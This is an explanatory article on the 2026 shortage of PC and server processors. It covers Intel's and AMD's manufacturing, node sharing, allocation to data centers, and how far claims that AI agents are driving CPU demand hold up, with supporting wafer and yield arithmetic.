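# The 2026 CPU shortage and the price rises at Intel and AMD

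## Who makes PC and server processors, and where

The 2026 CPU shortage is a worldwide shortage of PC and server processors. In March 2026, Korea's ET News reported that Intel was about to raise its processor prices, and Nikkei Asia soon reported the same of AMD, according to *Intel and AMD to increase CPU prices by 10–15 %* on the hardware news site HWCooling. That spring, a manager in the PC industry told Nikkei Asia that the processor shortage had become worse than the memory shortage, according to *PC manufacturers* on the German news site heise online. Few buyers had expected the shortage, because for years PC makers could get CPUs within a week or two of ordering.

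A CPU (central processing unit), or processor, is the general-purpose chip that runs a computer's programs and directs its other chips. AI servers need CPUs too, because the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of the arithmetic in AI work cannot run a machine on their own. Client CPUs go into laptops and desktops, and server CPUs go into data-center machines. Intel sells its server CPUs as Xeon, and AMD sells its as EPYC. The main difference between client and server CPUs is size. Server CPUs take up far more silicon because they have more cores, which are units that can each run a program by themselves. A mainstream AMD desktop chip has at most 16 cores, while the largest EPYC of 2026 has 256, according to IT之家's Chinese news report on its launch, *AMD发布第六代 EPYC Venice CPU* (2026).

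Intel and AMD both build x86 processors, so their chips run the same set of basic instructions. Intel introduced x86 in 1978, and most software for Windows PCs and servers is still written for it. A buyer who cannot get chips from one of the two companies therefore turns first to the other. Switching takes time because Intel and AMD chips need different circuit boards, so the PC maker has to redesign and retest the machine. The main alternative to x86 is another instruction set, Arm. Apple and Qualcomm use it for PC chips, and several cloud companies use it for server chips they design themselves.

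Intel is still larger than AMD. It had 66.1% of all x86 CPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from Mercury Research, a firm that tracks processor shipments, reported in Lilly's *AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market* (2026). AMD had nearly all the rest, and its share of server CPUs was 35.5%.

Such figures depend on what the analyst counts. Martin's *Intel's CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low* (2026) reports that Mercury also found Intel's share of x86 CPUs for PCs and servers had fallen below 70% in the second quarter of 2026, for the first time since 1995. Intel's share in the overall count was already 69.1% in the third quarter of 2025, so that count must include other chips, probably those that AMD makes for game consoles. For servers, the bank UBS gave Intel about 60% of the market in 2025 and AMD a little over 20%, according to *Intel,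 AMD notify customers in China of lengthy waits for CPUs*, a Reuters story carried by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Other makers had the remaining share of almost a fifth, presumably mostly with Arm chips.

Roughly one in nine x86 CPUs supplied in the third quarter of 2026 was a server chip. Jon Peddie Research put the total at 68.93 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel reclaims overall CPU market share for the first time since 2025*, and its own November 2026 report put server CPUs at 8.13 million. Server chips account for a considerably larger share of factory output because each one uses much more silicon.

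### Intel's factories and AMD's supplier

Intel designs its processors and makes most of them in its own factories. In 2025 its main production factories were in Oregon, Arizona, Ireland and Israel, according to Intel's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to the US securities regulator. Intel used nearly all of that capacity for its own products. It also buys from TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), the largest contract chipmaker, in recent years partly because its own factories could not yet match TSMC's best technology. By March 2026 most processors in Intel's newer Core Ultra line came from TSMC, according to HWCooling, and Intel does not control what the silicon for those chips costs.

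AMD owns no fabs. According to AMD's *Form 10-K*, TSMC makes the silicon for its processors, except for some older designs made by the American foundry GlobalFoundries. Partners in the Asia-Pacific region then package and test the chips. AMD has a stake in two of these partners, both joint ventures with the Chinese company Tongfu Microelectronics, but none in the foundries.

Intel and AMD face different limits on supply. Intel can shift capacity in its own factories from one product to another, but when they are full, it has no other supplier for chips that use the processes it developed. AMD can order more from TSMC if TSMC has capacity. AMD's processors compete for that capacity with chips from every other TSMC customer, including Nvidia, and with AMD's own AI accelerators.

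### From wafer to finished chip

Chipmaking starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across on which machines build many chips at once, layer by layer. Chipmakers measure factory capacity in wafers per month. A wafer of advanced processors commonly takes around three months to pass through the factory, a period called the cycle time. A company that starts more wafers in January will therefore have more chips to sell in spring at the earliest.

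A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, with its own machines, materials and design rules. Intel's nodes include Intel 7, Intel 3 and Intel 18A, and TSMC's include N3. Engineers design a processor for one node, and moving it to another means redesigning much of it. Idle machines for one node therefore don't help a customer waiting for a chip designed for another.

Not every chip on a wafer works. Yield is the share that does. Specks and flaws land more or less at random, so a large chip is more likely to catch one. In the simplest model, with D flaws per square centimetre and a chip of area A, the yield is

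Y = e^(−D·A)

At 0.2 flaws per square centimetre, the model gives a yield of about 45% for a chip of four square centimetres and about 82% for a chip of one square centimetre. This is one reason both companies now build large processors from several smaller pieces, which Intel calls tiles and AMD calls chiplets. Yield matters so much in a shortage because a fab that raises a chip's yield from 60% to 70% produces a sixth more good chips without any new machines.

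Finished wafers go from the fab to packaging, where workers and machines cut them into separate chips, called dies, join the dies that belong together, and test the result. The dies sit on a substrate, a small layered board that connects the silicon to the computer's circuit board. Processors built from several dies often need more advanced substrates, whose supply Intel already described as constrained in January 2026. Finished dies can't be packaged without substrates, so a substrate shortage can delay processors just as a wafer shortage can.

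Little of this capacity can grow within months. A new fab needs a building with clean rooms, then the tools, then a long period of tuning until the yield is high enough for commercial production. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns, and Intel has needed them for every node since Intel 4. Companies have to commit the money years ahead, based on a guess about demand. In 2025, Intel slowed construction of its new fab in Ohio and dropped plans for a fab in Germany and a packaging plant in Poland, writing that it was bringing spending into line with demand.

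Intel 7, the node that matters most for this shortage, needs no EUV machines, but it is old. Intel expected the node's share of production to fall in 2026, and a new line for it would probably start up just as customers were leaving. Within months, a chipmaker can raise yields, shorten the cycle time, run idle machines, or switch wafers to a different product on the same node. Switching wafers can quickly produce many more chips of one kind, but it leaves fewer of another.

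### Which products share a node

The table lists the processors that matter for the shortage, mostly by the code names that the industry uses for them.

| Processor | Sold as | Node of the main computing silicon | Shares a node with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raptor Lake (PC) | 13th and 14th Gen Core, later also Core 100 and 200 | Intel 7 | Sapphire Rapids, Emerald Rapids, input/output dies of Xeon 6 and Xeon 6+ |
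| Arrow Lake (PC) | Core Ultra Series 2 | TSMC N3; Intel 3 for some low-power laptop versions | Xeon 6 (the Intel 3 versions only) |
| Panther Lake (laptop) | Core Ultra Series 3 | Intel 18A | Wildcat Lake, Xeon 6+ |
| Wildcat Lake (laptop) | Core 300 | Intel 18A | Panther Lake, Xeon 6+ |
| Sapphire Rapids (server) | 4th Gen Xeon | Intel 7 | Raptor Lake, Emerald Rapids, input/output dies of Xeon 6 and Xeon 6+ |
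| Emerald Rapids (server) | 5th Gen Xeon | Intel 7 | Raptor Lake, Sapphire Rapids, input/output dies of Xeon 6 and Xeon 6+ |
| Xeon 6 (server) | Xeon 6 | Intel 3, with input/output dies on Intel 7 | Some Arrow Lake versions; all Intel 7 products |
| Xeon 6+ (server) | Xeon 6+ | Intel 18A, with input/output dies on Intel 7 | Panther Lake, Wildcat Lake; all Intel 7 products |
| Ryzen 9000, Ryzen AI 300 and 400 (PC) | Ryzen | TSMC 4 nm | 5th Gen EPYC |
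| Turin (server) | 5th Gen EPYC | TSMC 4 nm or 3 nm, depending on version | Ryzen |
| Venice (server) | 6th Gen EPYC | TSMC 2 nm, with input/output dies on 6 nm | No other processor in this table for its computing silicon |

The nodes for Raptor Lake, Panther Lake and the Xeons up to Xeon 6 match those in Intel's annual report. For the second Core Ultra series, the company lists Intel 3 or an outside foundry, depending on the version. The Wildcat Lake entry is based on heise online's reporting. AMD launched the sixth EPYC generation in July 2026, as it announced in *AAI 2026* (2026), and has confirmed that production on TSMC's 2 nm process is growing. The information that the input/output dies are 6 nm comes from IT之家's account of the launch.

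Intel's Core 200 and Core Ultra 200 names are easy to confuse. The Core 200 is a Raptor Lake chip made in Intel's own older fabs, while the Core Ultra 200 is a newer design made elsewhere.

The name Intel 7 is also confusing. Intel called this process, the last version of its 10-nanometer generation, 10 nm Enhanced SuperFin until 2021, then renamed it to bring its numbering closer to rival foundries'. The 7 does not measure anything on the chip, so news reports that call these processors "7nm" are imprecise. Intel now dates the start of Intel 7 production to 2017, so it seems to include the earlier 10-nanometer versions under the new name.

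In 2025, Intel still used Intel 7, an old process, for most of the processors it made itself, measured by revenue, and it expected the process to account for almost half in 2026. Intel 7 chips brought in almost half of PC product sales. The third, fourth and fifth Xeon generations, all of which Intel assigns to Intel 7, brought in more than half of server product sales, and Intel expected them to do so again in 2026. Intel made the wafers for all these chips at two sites, Arizona and Israel, and Arizona was also bringing up Intel 18A at the time.

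Switching orders from Emerald Rapids to the newer Xeon 6 only partly relieves the pressure on Intel 7 production. Xeon 6's compute dies use Intel 3, which Intel makes in Ireland. But its input/output die, which handles traffic between the cores and the rest of the machine, still comes from the same older Intel 7 lines as Raptor Lake laptop processors.

AMD has a milder version of the same conflict. Its desktop Ryzen 9000 chips and the standard fifth-generation EPYC use the same computing chiplet, so AMD can put a good chiplet into either. The newest server chips, Venice, are made on a separate node by the same supplier.

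### How processors reach buyers

Intel and AMD sell processors to OEMs (original equipment manufacturers), which sell computers under their own brands, and to ODMs (original design manufacturers), which design and build computers for those brands. Large cloud companies buy server CPUs directly or inside servers that others build for them. Distributors buy in bulk and resell to smaller computer makers and to shops, which handle only a minority of processors.

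Intel's customers can typically cancel, change or delay an order with little or no notice and without penalty. AMD works from its customers' forecasts, and its agreements do not usually require minimum purchases. In a shortage, these terms give buyers a reason to order more than they need and cancel the surplus later, so chipmakers cannot easily tell how much their customers really need. The terms also give buyers little assurance of future supply. Long-term supply agreements offer more, but Intel said in January 2026 that it enters into them from time to time.

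A processor has no single price either. The maker publishes a list price, but large buyers negotiate a contract price that is usually well below it, and rebates can lower that price again after the sale. A chipmaker can therefore charge a PC maker more by reducing its discount without changing the list price. HWCooling pointed out that prices for large PC makers could for this reason rise more steeply than shop prices for boxed processors. It added that shop prices could still rise without a change in the list price if Intel charged its distributors more.

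Average selling prices, which both companies discuss in their accounts, cannot by themselves establish a price increase. They rise when the same chip costs more, but also when customers choose more expensive chips. AMD's *Form 10-K/A* (2026), a correction to its annual report, attributes a 51% rise in client revenue in 2025 mainly to 15% more processors sold and a 31% higher average price. The original report had the two percentages reversed.

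When orders exceed output, who gets the chips depends on allocation as well as price. Allocation is how the supplier divides its output among its products and customers. An Intel 7 wafer can carry Raptor Lake chips for laptops or Xeon chips for data centers, and Intel chooses which before the wafer enters the fab. Later it decides which buyers receive the finished chips and how many. As a result, the lead time, which is the wait between ordering a part and receiving it, can differ widely between two buyers of the same processor. A buyer with a small allocation may not be able to shorten it by offering more money.

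## 2025 to spring 2026: why AI data centers began to need more CPUs

In the first years of the AI boom, data-center owners spent most of their AI budgets on accelerators (GPUs and similar chips). They bought CPUs for AI mainly to keep the accelerators running. AMD (2026) told investors in May 2026 that it first saw signs in 2025 that AI was raising CPU demand, and that the increase had since sped up considerably. It said the main reason was agentic AI. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps by running software tools, and most of those tools run on CPUs.

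### What the CPU does in an AI server

An AI server usually holds several accelerators and one or two host CPUs. The host CPU loads the model from storage into the accelerators' memory. It turns incoming text into tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes as numbers. It also groups requests from different users into batches and sends the batches to the accelerators. Meanwhile, it handles traffic to disks, the network and other servers. The news site The Stack, citing Intel, also lists memory paging (moving data between fast and slow memory) and scheduling work across many machines among the CPU's jobs.

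When a data center trains a model or answers simple chatbot questions, its CPUs do little work compared with its accelerators. One CPU could therefore serve four to eight GPUs, a range that Tom's Hardware still gave as current in spring 2026. The CPU still has to be fast, because an expensive GPU sits idle while it waits for data.

### One coding task, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug. A CPU first sets up a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can run commands on a copy of the program without affecting anything else. The agent's control software, which also runs on a CPU, assembles a prompt from the user's request, the agent's standing instructions and a description of the available tools. An accelerator then runs the language model in two phases. Prefill processes the whole prompt, and decode generates the answer one token at a time.

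That answer is often a request for a tool, such as a command that opens a file. The control software reads the tool's name and arguments from the model's output, starts a new process in the sandbox, collects the result, and returns it to the model for the next round (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *AgentCgroup*). A few rounds later the model generates a change to the code and a command to run the program's tests, which run on the CPU. If the tests fail, the error messages go back to the accelerator and the loop continues. In 136 of the 144 coding tasks that Zheng and colleagues recorded, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row.

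*Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) divides the work in the same way, with the GPU running the model and the CPU handling routing, retrieval, tool execution and checking. A research agent adds web searches and database queries, which also use CPUs in other servers. An agent that operates office software needs a whole simulated desktop.

Training agents creates more work of this kind. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts thousands of tasks and software scores each attempt so training can favor what worked. Each attempt at a coding task needs one sandbox for the agent and often a second for the tests that score it. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amazon created 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 such training runs in two weeks of October 2026.

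### How much of the work falls on CPUs

Raj, Kundu and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Intel timed five kinds of AI agent on two machines for their 2025 paper, *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*. Machine 1 had a 64-core Intel Xeon 6 CPU and an Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 GPU. Machine 2 had a 72-core Nvidia Grace CPU and a faster GPU, the H200. The table shows the share of total running time spent on each agent's main tool. The model and other steps took the rest.

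| Task | Main tool | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from documents | Search through 115 GB of text | 81–83% | up to 89% |
| Chemistry, heavy molecules | Calculation of molecular shapes | 85% | 88% |
| Answering questions from the web | Summarizing web pages | 48–55% | 40–45% |
| Coding | Running commands and Python programs | 25–38% | up to 65% |
| Mathematics | Outside calculator service | about 12% | about 23% |

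In the coding tests, the model finished sooner on the faster GPU, so the commands took up a larger share of the total time. That share can therefore rise as GPUs get faster, even if agents stay the same. Some of the high shares, however, come from the choice of tools. The document search compared each question with every passage, while many commercial systems use a faster approximate search, and a CPU program summarized web pages, which a language model could have done instead. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, which is small for 2026. A larger model would usually take longer, so the tools' share would be smaller.

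A later study co-written by Souvik Kundu of Intel, one of the earlier study's two lead contacts, had a very different result. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (2026), Yuan, Nayak and colleagues ran Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code on five sets of tasks, using two open models of about 30 billion parameters and two Nvidia H100 GPUs. Tools took only 2–29% of the running time, and the language model took the rest. The tools' share was highest in a set of research tasks with many web searches and page downloads, and a CPU does little while it waits for a page.

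In a sales paper, AMD uses only the high end of this evidence, saying that CPU-based tools and coordination take up 50–90% of an agent's running time. Several of the results from Raj and colleagues fall in that range, but none from Yuan and colleagues do.

Running time is a poor guide to how many CPUs an agent needs. In the tasks that Zheng and colleagues recorded, work outside the model took 55–60% of the time, but most of that was spent starting the sandbox and the agent. Average CPU use was below 14% of a single core. Memory would have run out before CPU capacity. The test machine's 128 GB had room for 32 to 64 agents at peak memory demand, and even 64 agents would have used less than 36% of its 24 cores.

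Not all work outside the language model runs on CPUs. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared ten agent applications and found that tools and their environments took at least as much time as the model in five of them. In one of the five, an automated research agent, experiments took 90% of the time, but they ran in sandboxes with GPUs.

Agents need CPU capacity that is ready at short notice. *AgentLens* (2026) reports that tools run rarely but use the CPU heavily when they do. In MetaGPT and SWE-agent, two of the agent frameworks it covers, a running tool kept about 1.3 cores busy on average. Amazon reserved two virtual CPUs (usually equal to one core) and 8 GB of memory for a typical coding sandbox, for as long as the sandbox existed. Yan and colleagues found that such sandboxes spent 74–91% of that time waiting for the model, and that programs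 in a sample of 198 sandboxes used only 10.5% of the reserved CPU capacity.

A data center can therefore run short of CPUs while most of its cores are idle. Operators could pack more sandboxes onto each CPU, but they would risk delays whenever many tools ran at once. These delays affect some tasks more than others. In a test of mixed agents in *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026), adding one core and limiting how many tools ran at once made a question-answering task 5.4 times faster. Another task, which lost CPU capacity as a result, took only 28% longer.

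Energy measurements vary just as much. On the H200 machine, Raj and colleagues attributed 61% of the energy above idle to the CPU in document search, but only 10–33% in coding, depending on how many tasks ran at once. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports that CPUs, memory and other parts drew 41–45% of a server's power, and GPUs drew the rest. That split hardly changed between a coding agent, mathematics problems and ordinary requests, so it mostly reflects the test machine, which had two 330-watt CPUs and two 600-watt GPUs. It is weak evidence that agents shift work to the CPU.

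### The claim of one CPU per accelerator

In April 2026, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in the company's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026) for the first quarter that customers were installing more server CPUs for each accelerator than before. He told analysts, in remarks quoted by The Stack, that the ratio of CPUs to GPUs for inference, the running of finished models, had gone from 1:8 to 1:4 and was moving towards parity "or even better". In May, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, described a similar change, from 1:4 or 1:8 to something closer to 1:1, but said the ratio was "very hard to call exactly".

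Tan cited conversations with customers and the pattern of demand. AMD cited customers' long-term forecasts and its own analysis of their workloads. Outsiders can check little of this, and neither company backed the ratio with a count of installed chips. Both companies also profit if people believe the ratio, because buyers who expect CPUs to stay scarce have reason to order early or sign long contracts. Investors respond too. Intel's shares rose 24% the day after it reported its results and Tan made these remarks.

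Many of the later reports do not add independent evidence. TrendForce's *Intel Says AI Inference Pushes CPU Ratio From 1:8 Toward 1:1* (2026) repeats what Tan said, and in July TrendForce (2026) itself expected the ratio of CPUs to GPUs to shift from 1:4 or 1:8 to about 1:1. *The Great Rebalance*, also from TrendForce, forecasts one CPU for every one or two GPUs. It cites an estimate by Arm, which also earns money from CPUs, that each gigawatt of data-center power will need 120 million CPU cores for agents, up from 30 million. AMD's 192-core EPYC is rated at 500 watts, or 2.6 watts per core, so 120 million such cores would draw about 310 megawatts, nearly a third of the gigawatt.

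Google and Amazon Web Services said that inference was making CPUs more important, according to Constellation Research's *Intel Q1 better than expected, aims for CPU renaissance* (2026). Both buy CPUs in large numbers, but they also design their own, so they are not neutral. Google also signed a long-term agreement with Intel, which is better evidence than a prediction because it commits the company.

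The ratio is also a loose measure because it counts chips of very different sizes. A data center that replaces its 64-core CPUs with the same number of 256-core ones has four times as many cores, but its ratio stays the same. In TrendForce's *ARM CEO Says Agentic AI May Drive CPU Core Counts to 512*, Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, says that CPUs may never outnumber GPUs as chips, but that their cores could. The ratio also depends on which machines are counted. AMD's *Agentic AI Changes the CPU/GPU Equation* argues that agents need whole racks of CPU servers beside the GPU racks, which a count based on the design of a single AI server would miss. A higher ratio doesn't necessarily help Intel or AMD, since Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks already pair 72 GPUs with 36 of Nvidia's own CPUs.

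In one set of Amazon's experiments, Yan and colleagues used 16 GPUs per training run and kept 128 attempts going at once. At two virtual CPUs per attempt, that is 16 virtual CPUs, or about eight cores, for each GPU, so a single 128-core processor could run the agents' sandboxes for all 16 GPUs. This rough estimate leaves out host CPUs, scoring sandboxes and other software, and heavier tools would need more, but it is far below one CPU per GPU. The evidence supports a rise in the number of CPUs per accelerator much better than it supports a 1:1 ratio.

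The same study helps explain why data centers could outbid PC makers. Yan and colleagues estimated that the sandboxes cost 1.7–4.0% as much as the GPUs. Even at 4.0%, a 20% increase in the sandbox cost would equal only 0.8% of the GPU cost, and an operator would rather pay that than leave GPUs waiting.

### AMD's forecast doubles in six months

In November 2025, AMD expected the worldwide market for server CPUs to grow by about 18% a year, to roughly $60 billion in 2030. In May 2026, AMD raised this to more than 35% a year and more than $120 billion. Dividing each 2030 figure by five years of growth gives the size of the market in 2025 that it implies:

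60 / 1.18^5 ≈ 26.2

120 / 1.35^5 ≈ 26.8

Both forecasts start from a market of $26–27 billion, so the difference between them comes almost entirely from AMD's changed view of future growth.

Most of the new total depends on AI. Su divided the market into general-purpose servers, host CPUs for accelerators, and CPUs that run agents' work. She expected general-purpose demand to grow at a low double-digit rate and agents to contribute the largest part of the increase. If the whole 2025 market were general-purpose and grew by 12% a year, it would reach about $47 billion in 2030. AI would then have to supply more than $70 billion, or about 60% of the forecast.

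The forecast is in dollars, and newer server CPUs have more cores and cost more, so the number of processors sold need not grow four and a half times. AMD also has a stake in the forecast, because it aims for more than half of this market. That share would bring it over $60 billion a year, as much as AMD had expected, six months earlier, the whole market to be worth.

AMD's recent sales partly supported its decision to raise its forecast. Its server CPU revenue grew by more than 50% year over year in the first quarter of 2026, and AMD said the growth came more from higher unit sales than from higher prices. It expected growth of more than 70% in the second quarter.

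### Old servers that were due for replacement

Some of this demand would have come without agents. Companies commonly keep a server for five or six years, so many machines from the buying boom of 2020 and 2021 were due for replacement in 2025 and 2026. New processors do more work per watt, which gives owners a reason not to delay replacing old servers. In January 2026, Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026) for the fourth quarter named this replacement cycle as a continuing source of demand, alongside AI demand that would increase the total number of servers in use.

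A month later, the analyst Burke (2026), in *Can the CPU Market Meet Agentic AI Demand?*, blamed the shortage on agents and reinforcement learning and rejected ordinary server replacement as the cause. That goes too far, because Intel still named replacement even though it had good reason to stress AI, which promises longer growth. AMD's sales to ordinary businesses and to cloud companies also each grew by more than 50% in the first quarter. Businesses buy servers for AI too, but growth that broad is hard to explain by agents alone.

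The published figures are too broad to divide CPU demand exactly between AI and the replacement of old servers. Intel said in April that "AI-driven" businesses brought in 60% of its revenue, but its entire data-center division brought in only about 38%, so the label must also cover other products, presumably including AI PCs. The two causes also overlap, because a data center that is short of electricity can replace old servers with fewer, more efficient ones and use the saved power for GPUs.

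Intel said in January 2026 that AI was raising demand for its newest Xeons and also for the older Sapphire Rapids and Emerald Rapids. Those older server chips are made on the same Intel 7 process as Raptor Lake PC chips, so orders for them competed with PC makers' orders for manufacturing capacity, whether or not AI was the reason. Intel had already begun to shift wafers towards servers in the third quarter of 2025.

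## Late 2025 to early 2026: Intel and AMD put server chips first

A fab that makes PC and server chips on the same node can switch between them without buying new machines. Each product needs its own set of photomasks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. Intel could therefore shift capacity from Raptor Lake to Xeon by changing which wafers it started each week. It could not turn a half-finished PC wafer into server chips, because the first layers already fix the design.

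A switch therefore has no effect on output until a full cycle time has passed. Suppose a production line starts ten wafers a week, eight with PC chips and two with server chips, and each wafer takes 13 weeks. In week 1 the company changes the split to six and four. For the next 13 weeks the line still delivers eight PC wafers and two server wafers a week, although buyers already want twice as many server chips. The company can fill the gap only from any stock it has. After those 13 weeks, PC output falls by a quarter, but server processors usually spend longer in packaging and testing, so for some weeks buyers get fewer PC chips and no additional server chips.

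### Intel runs out of stock

On its October 2025 earnings call, Intel told investors that supply was tightest on Intel 7 and on Intel 10, an older version of the same manufacturing process. It did not plan to add capacity on either, and it expected the shortage to be worst in the first quarter of 2026.

Intel said on 22 January 2026 that it had used up the stock that helped it meet demand in the second half of 2025. It had begun shifting production towards server wafers in the third quarter, but those wafers would not leave the fab until late in the first quarter of 2026. That is about five months or more after the third quarter ended, while an advanced wafer commonly takes around three months to make. Intel did not explain the difference. It may have changed the mix gradually, and wafers also move more slowly through a full fab because they queue at the busiest machines.

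Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, told analysts in the question session that the company's stock of finished chips had fallen to 40% of its peak and that it was living "hand-to-mouth" on whatever came out of the fab, according to a transcript published by AlphaStreet, a financial site. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, asked how this could happen to a company with its own factories and $11.6 billion of inventory. A chipmaker's inventory also includes unfinished wafers and products that few customers want, so the total is a poor guide to how many Xeons Intel can ship next week.

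Zinsner blamed the forecast, saying that about six months earlier, all the hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) Intel spoke to had expected to buy CPUs with more cores, but not a larger number of them. The number then rose rapidly in the third and fourth quarters. Some of the increase may have been early buying. According to RTÉ, a distributor told Reuters that customers in China had brought forward CPU purchases when memory prices began to rise, to lock in those prices.

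The semiconductor consultant Webb (2026), in *Intel Foundry*, put more of the blame on Intel. He noted that Intel was short of chips even though its sales and market share had been falling. In his account, Intel had planned to replace Intel 7 with Intel 3 and 18A, and had apparently removed Intel 7 capacity, assuming customers would follow. Many customers instead reordered Sapphire Rapids and Raptor Lake, which were cheaper and good enough. Intel could once force such customers onto newer products, but now they could switch to AMD or Arm chips.

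Webb's explanation and Zinsner's are compatible. A company that expects flat unit sales and a move to newer nodes has two reasons not to invest in an old one. Intel's position in October fits Webb's account, though he only inferred that machines had been removed. His claim in March that demand for Intel 3 had not grown as expected is less convincing, because Intel said in April that demand exceeded supply in all its businesses, especially for Xeon, and that its Intel 3 server chips were in full volume production. Poor yields, to which Reuters attributed Intel's difficulties, mattered most on 18A, where Tan said they were improving by 7–8% a month. They do not explain a shortage on a process as mature as Intel 7.

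Intel's refusal to add capacity lasted about three months. In January Zinsner said Intel was buying tools for its 10-nanometer generation as well as for Intel 3 and 18A, and would start more wafers on Intel 7 every quarter. Intel planned to wind down the additional Intel 7 production gradually from 2027, according to the Miami Herald's *Intel CFO David Zinsner says CPU demand is set for 'explosive growth'*.

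New tools take time, so Intel first tried to get more from its existing machines through better yields and shorter cycle times. Better yields add good chips every week for as long as they last, while a shorter cycle time mostly gives a one-time increase in output. If a line starts 10,000 wafers a week and the cycle time falls from 13 weeks to 12, an extra 10,000 wafers come out during the change. After that, output returns to 10,000 a week unless the company can also start more wafers.

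### Who got Intel's chips

Intel openly put data centers first. Zinsner told analysts that in its PC business, Intel was concentrating on mid-range and expensive chips and paying less attention to the cheapest, and that it would send any excess capacity to data centers. But he said Intel could not "completely vacate the client market", partly because the big computer makers buy both PC and server chips. Tan said hyperscalers were willing to sign long-term agreements, and that Intel gave priority to their CPU orders.

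Memory supply also affected how Intel allocated its processors. Tan did not want to send processors to customers who lacked the memory to finish their computers, so Intel tried to find out which customers had secured it. He said that the larger PC makers and cloud companies had better access to memory and that smaller companies were scrambling for it. A small PC maker could therefore be passed over for processors because it lacked memory.

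To compensate PC makers, Intel planned to use more silicon from outside suppliers for client chips and keep its own wafers for servers where it could. This eased demand on its fabs but did not increase the supply of Raptor Lake chips, which only Intel's own process can make. PC makers could get more of the newer Core Ultra chips, usually for more expensive laptops. Outside silicon also cost Intel more. Operating profit in its products business fell by about $200 million from the third quarter to the fourth, which Intel attributed to more outsourced products and seasonally higher expenses.

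### What one wafer can earn

Simple geometry shows why a small increase in server chips can remove many PC chips from the market. A standard formula estimates how many whole dies fit on a round wafer of diameter d, if each die has area S:

N = π(d/2)² / S − πd / √(2S)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. The table applies the formula to a 300 mm wafer, using approximate die areas for the largest desktop Raptor Lake and for the largest version of Emerald Rapids, which joins two dies in one processor. The prices are Intel's approximate list prices at launch for the Core i9-14900K and the 64-core Xeon Platinum 8592+.

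| | Raptor Lake | Emerald Rapids |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed area of one die | 257 mm² | 763 mm² |
| Whole dies per wafer | 233 | 68 |
| Dies per processor | 1 | 2 |
| Processors per wafer, before defects | 233 | 34 |
| Assumed list price | $589 | $11,600 |
| Revenue per wafer, before defects | $137,000 | $394,000 |

Under these assumptions, the server wafer brings in almost three times as much revenue as the PC wafer, but this depends heavily on the Xeon's price. One server processor displaces about 6.9 PC chips, so it has to sell for 6.9 times as much, or roughly $4,000, to bring in the same revenue. Large cloud companies pay well below list price, and a discount of about 65% on the Xeon would erase its advantage if the PC chip still sold at full price. Many other Xeon models have much lower list prices than this one.

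Defects also narrow the gap. With 0.1 flaws per square centimetre, the simple yield model gives about 180 good PC chips per wafer, which bring in about $106,000, or about 16 good server processors, which bring in about $185,000. In practice Intel can save many flawed dies by switching off the faulty cores and selling them as cheaper models. Server processors also cost more to package and test, so the difference in profit is smaller than the difference in revenue.

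The revenue advantage of server chips is much larger at the cheap end of the PC market. If the 233 PC chips sold for $200 each, the wafer would bring in only about $47,000, before defects. The cheapest laptop chips use smaller dies than the example's, so more fit on a wafer, but they still bring in far less than the top desktop model. This fits Intel's decision to neglect the low end first.

The effect on PC supply is large regardless of prices. One million more of these two-die Xeons would need about 29,000 wafers, enough for almost seven million of the desktop chips. Smaller versions of Emerald Rapids have a single die, so each displaces fewer desktop chips. Xeon 6 uses Intel 7 only for its input/output dies, and an Intel 7 wafer of these dies can support more server processors than a wafer of Emerald Rapids, if Intel has enough Intel 3 wafers for the cores.

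### The shift appears in sales figures

Intel's results for the fourth quarter of 2025 already showed the change. Client revenue fell 4% from the third quarter, to $8.2 billion, while revenue from data centers and AI rose 15%, to $4.7 billion. Intel said the data-center figure would have been "meaningfully higher" with more supply. Unit sales of chips for AI PCs, Intel's label for machines with its Core Ultra processors, rose 16%. Since total client revenue still fell, sales of older chips, most of which are made on Intel 7, must have dropped considerably.

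Mercury Research reached a similar conclusion in February 2026 from its count of processor shipments. PC Gamer's *AMD's desktop CPU market share climbs almost 10 percent from last year* quotes it as saying that Intel "intentionally reallocated manufacturing to server CPUs earlier in the year". This reduced Intel's ability to supply PC processors, especially laptop chips. In the fourth quarter, normally a strong one, Intel shipped far fewer laptop chips than in the third quarter and fewer than a year earlier. Mercury also said the switch took several months and left a temporary gap in output, according to heise online's *Processors*.

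Mercury's figures for AMD's share of x86 units, also reported by heise online, show where Intel lost ground.

| | Q4 2024 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop CPUs | 23.8% | 21.9% | 26.0% |
| Desktop CPUs | 26.9% | 33.6% | 36.4% |
| Server CPUs | 25.7% | 27.8% | 28.8% |

AMD's share grew most in laptops between the third and fourth quarters, which fits Mercury's account. Part of that gain was a recovery from an unusually low third quarter. AMD's desktop share had been growing for a year, so Intel's shortage can explain only part of the increase there.

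Intel's server shipments grew at nearly twice the seasonal average in the fourth quarter, according to Mercury's figures in HotHardware's *AMD Surges To 36% Desktop CPU Share*. The wafers that Intel had moved to servers were still in the fab, so the growth must have come mainly from stock and from wafers started earlier. That would help explain why so little stock remained in January.

Mercury found that total x86 shipments fell from the third quarter to the fourth, partly because Sony and Microsoft needed fewer chips for their aging game consoles. Jon Peddie Research reported a 2.7% rise, which heise online linked to server, desktop and laptop processors. Console chips probably account for at least some of the difference. The PC and server total could rise slightly despite a shortage at Intel because AMD was selling more.

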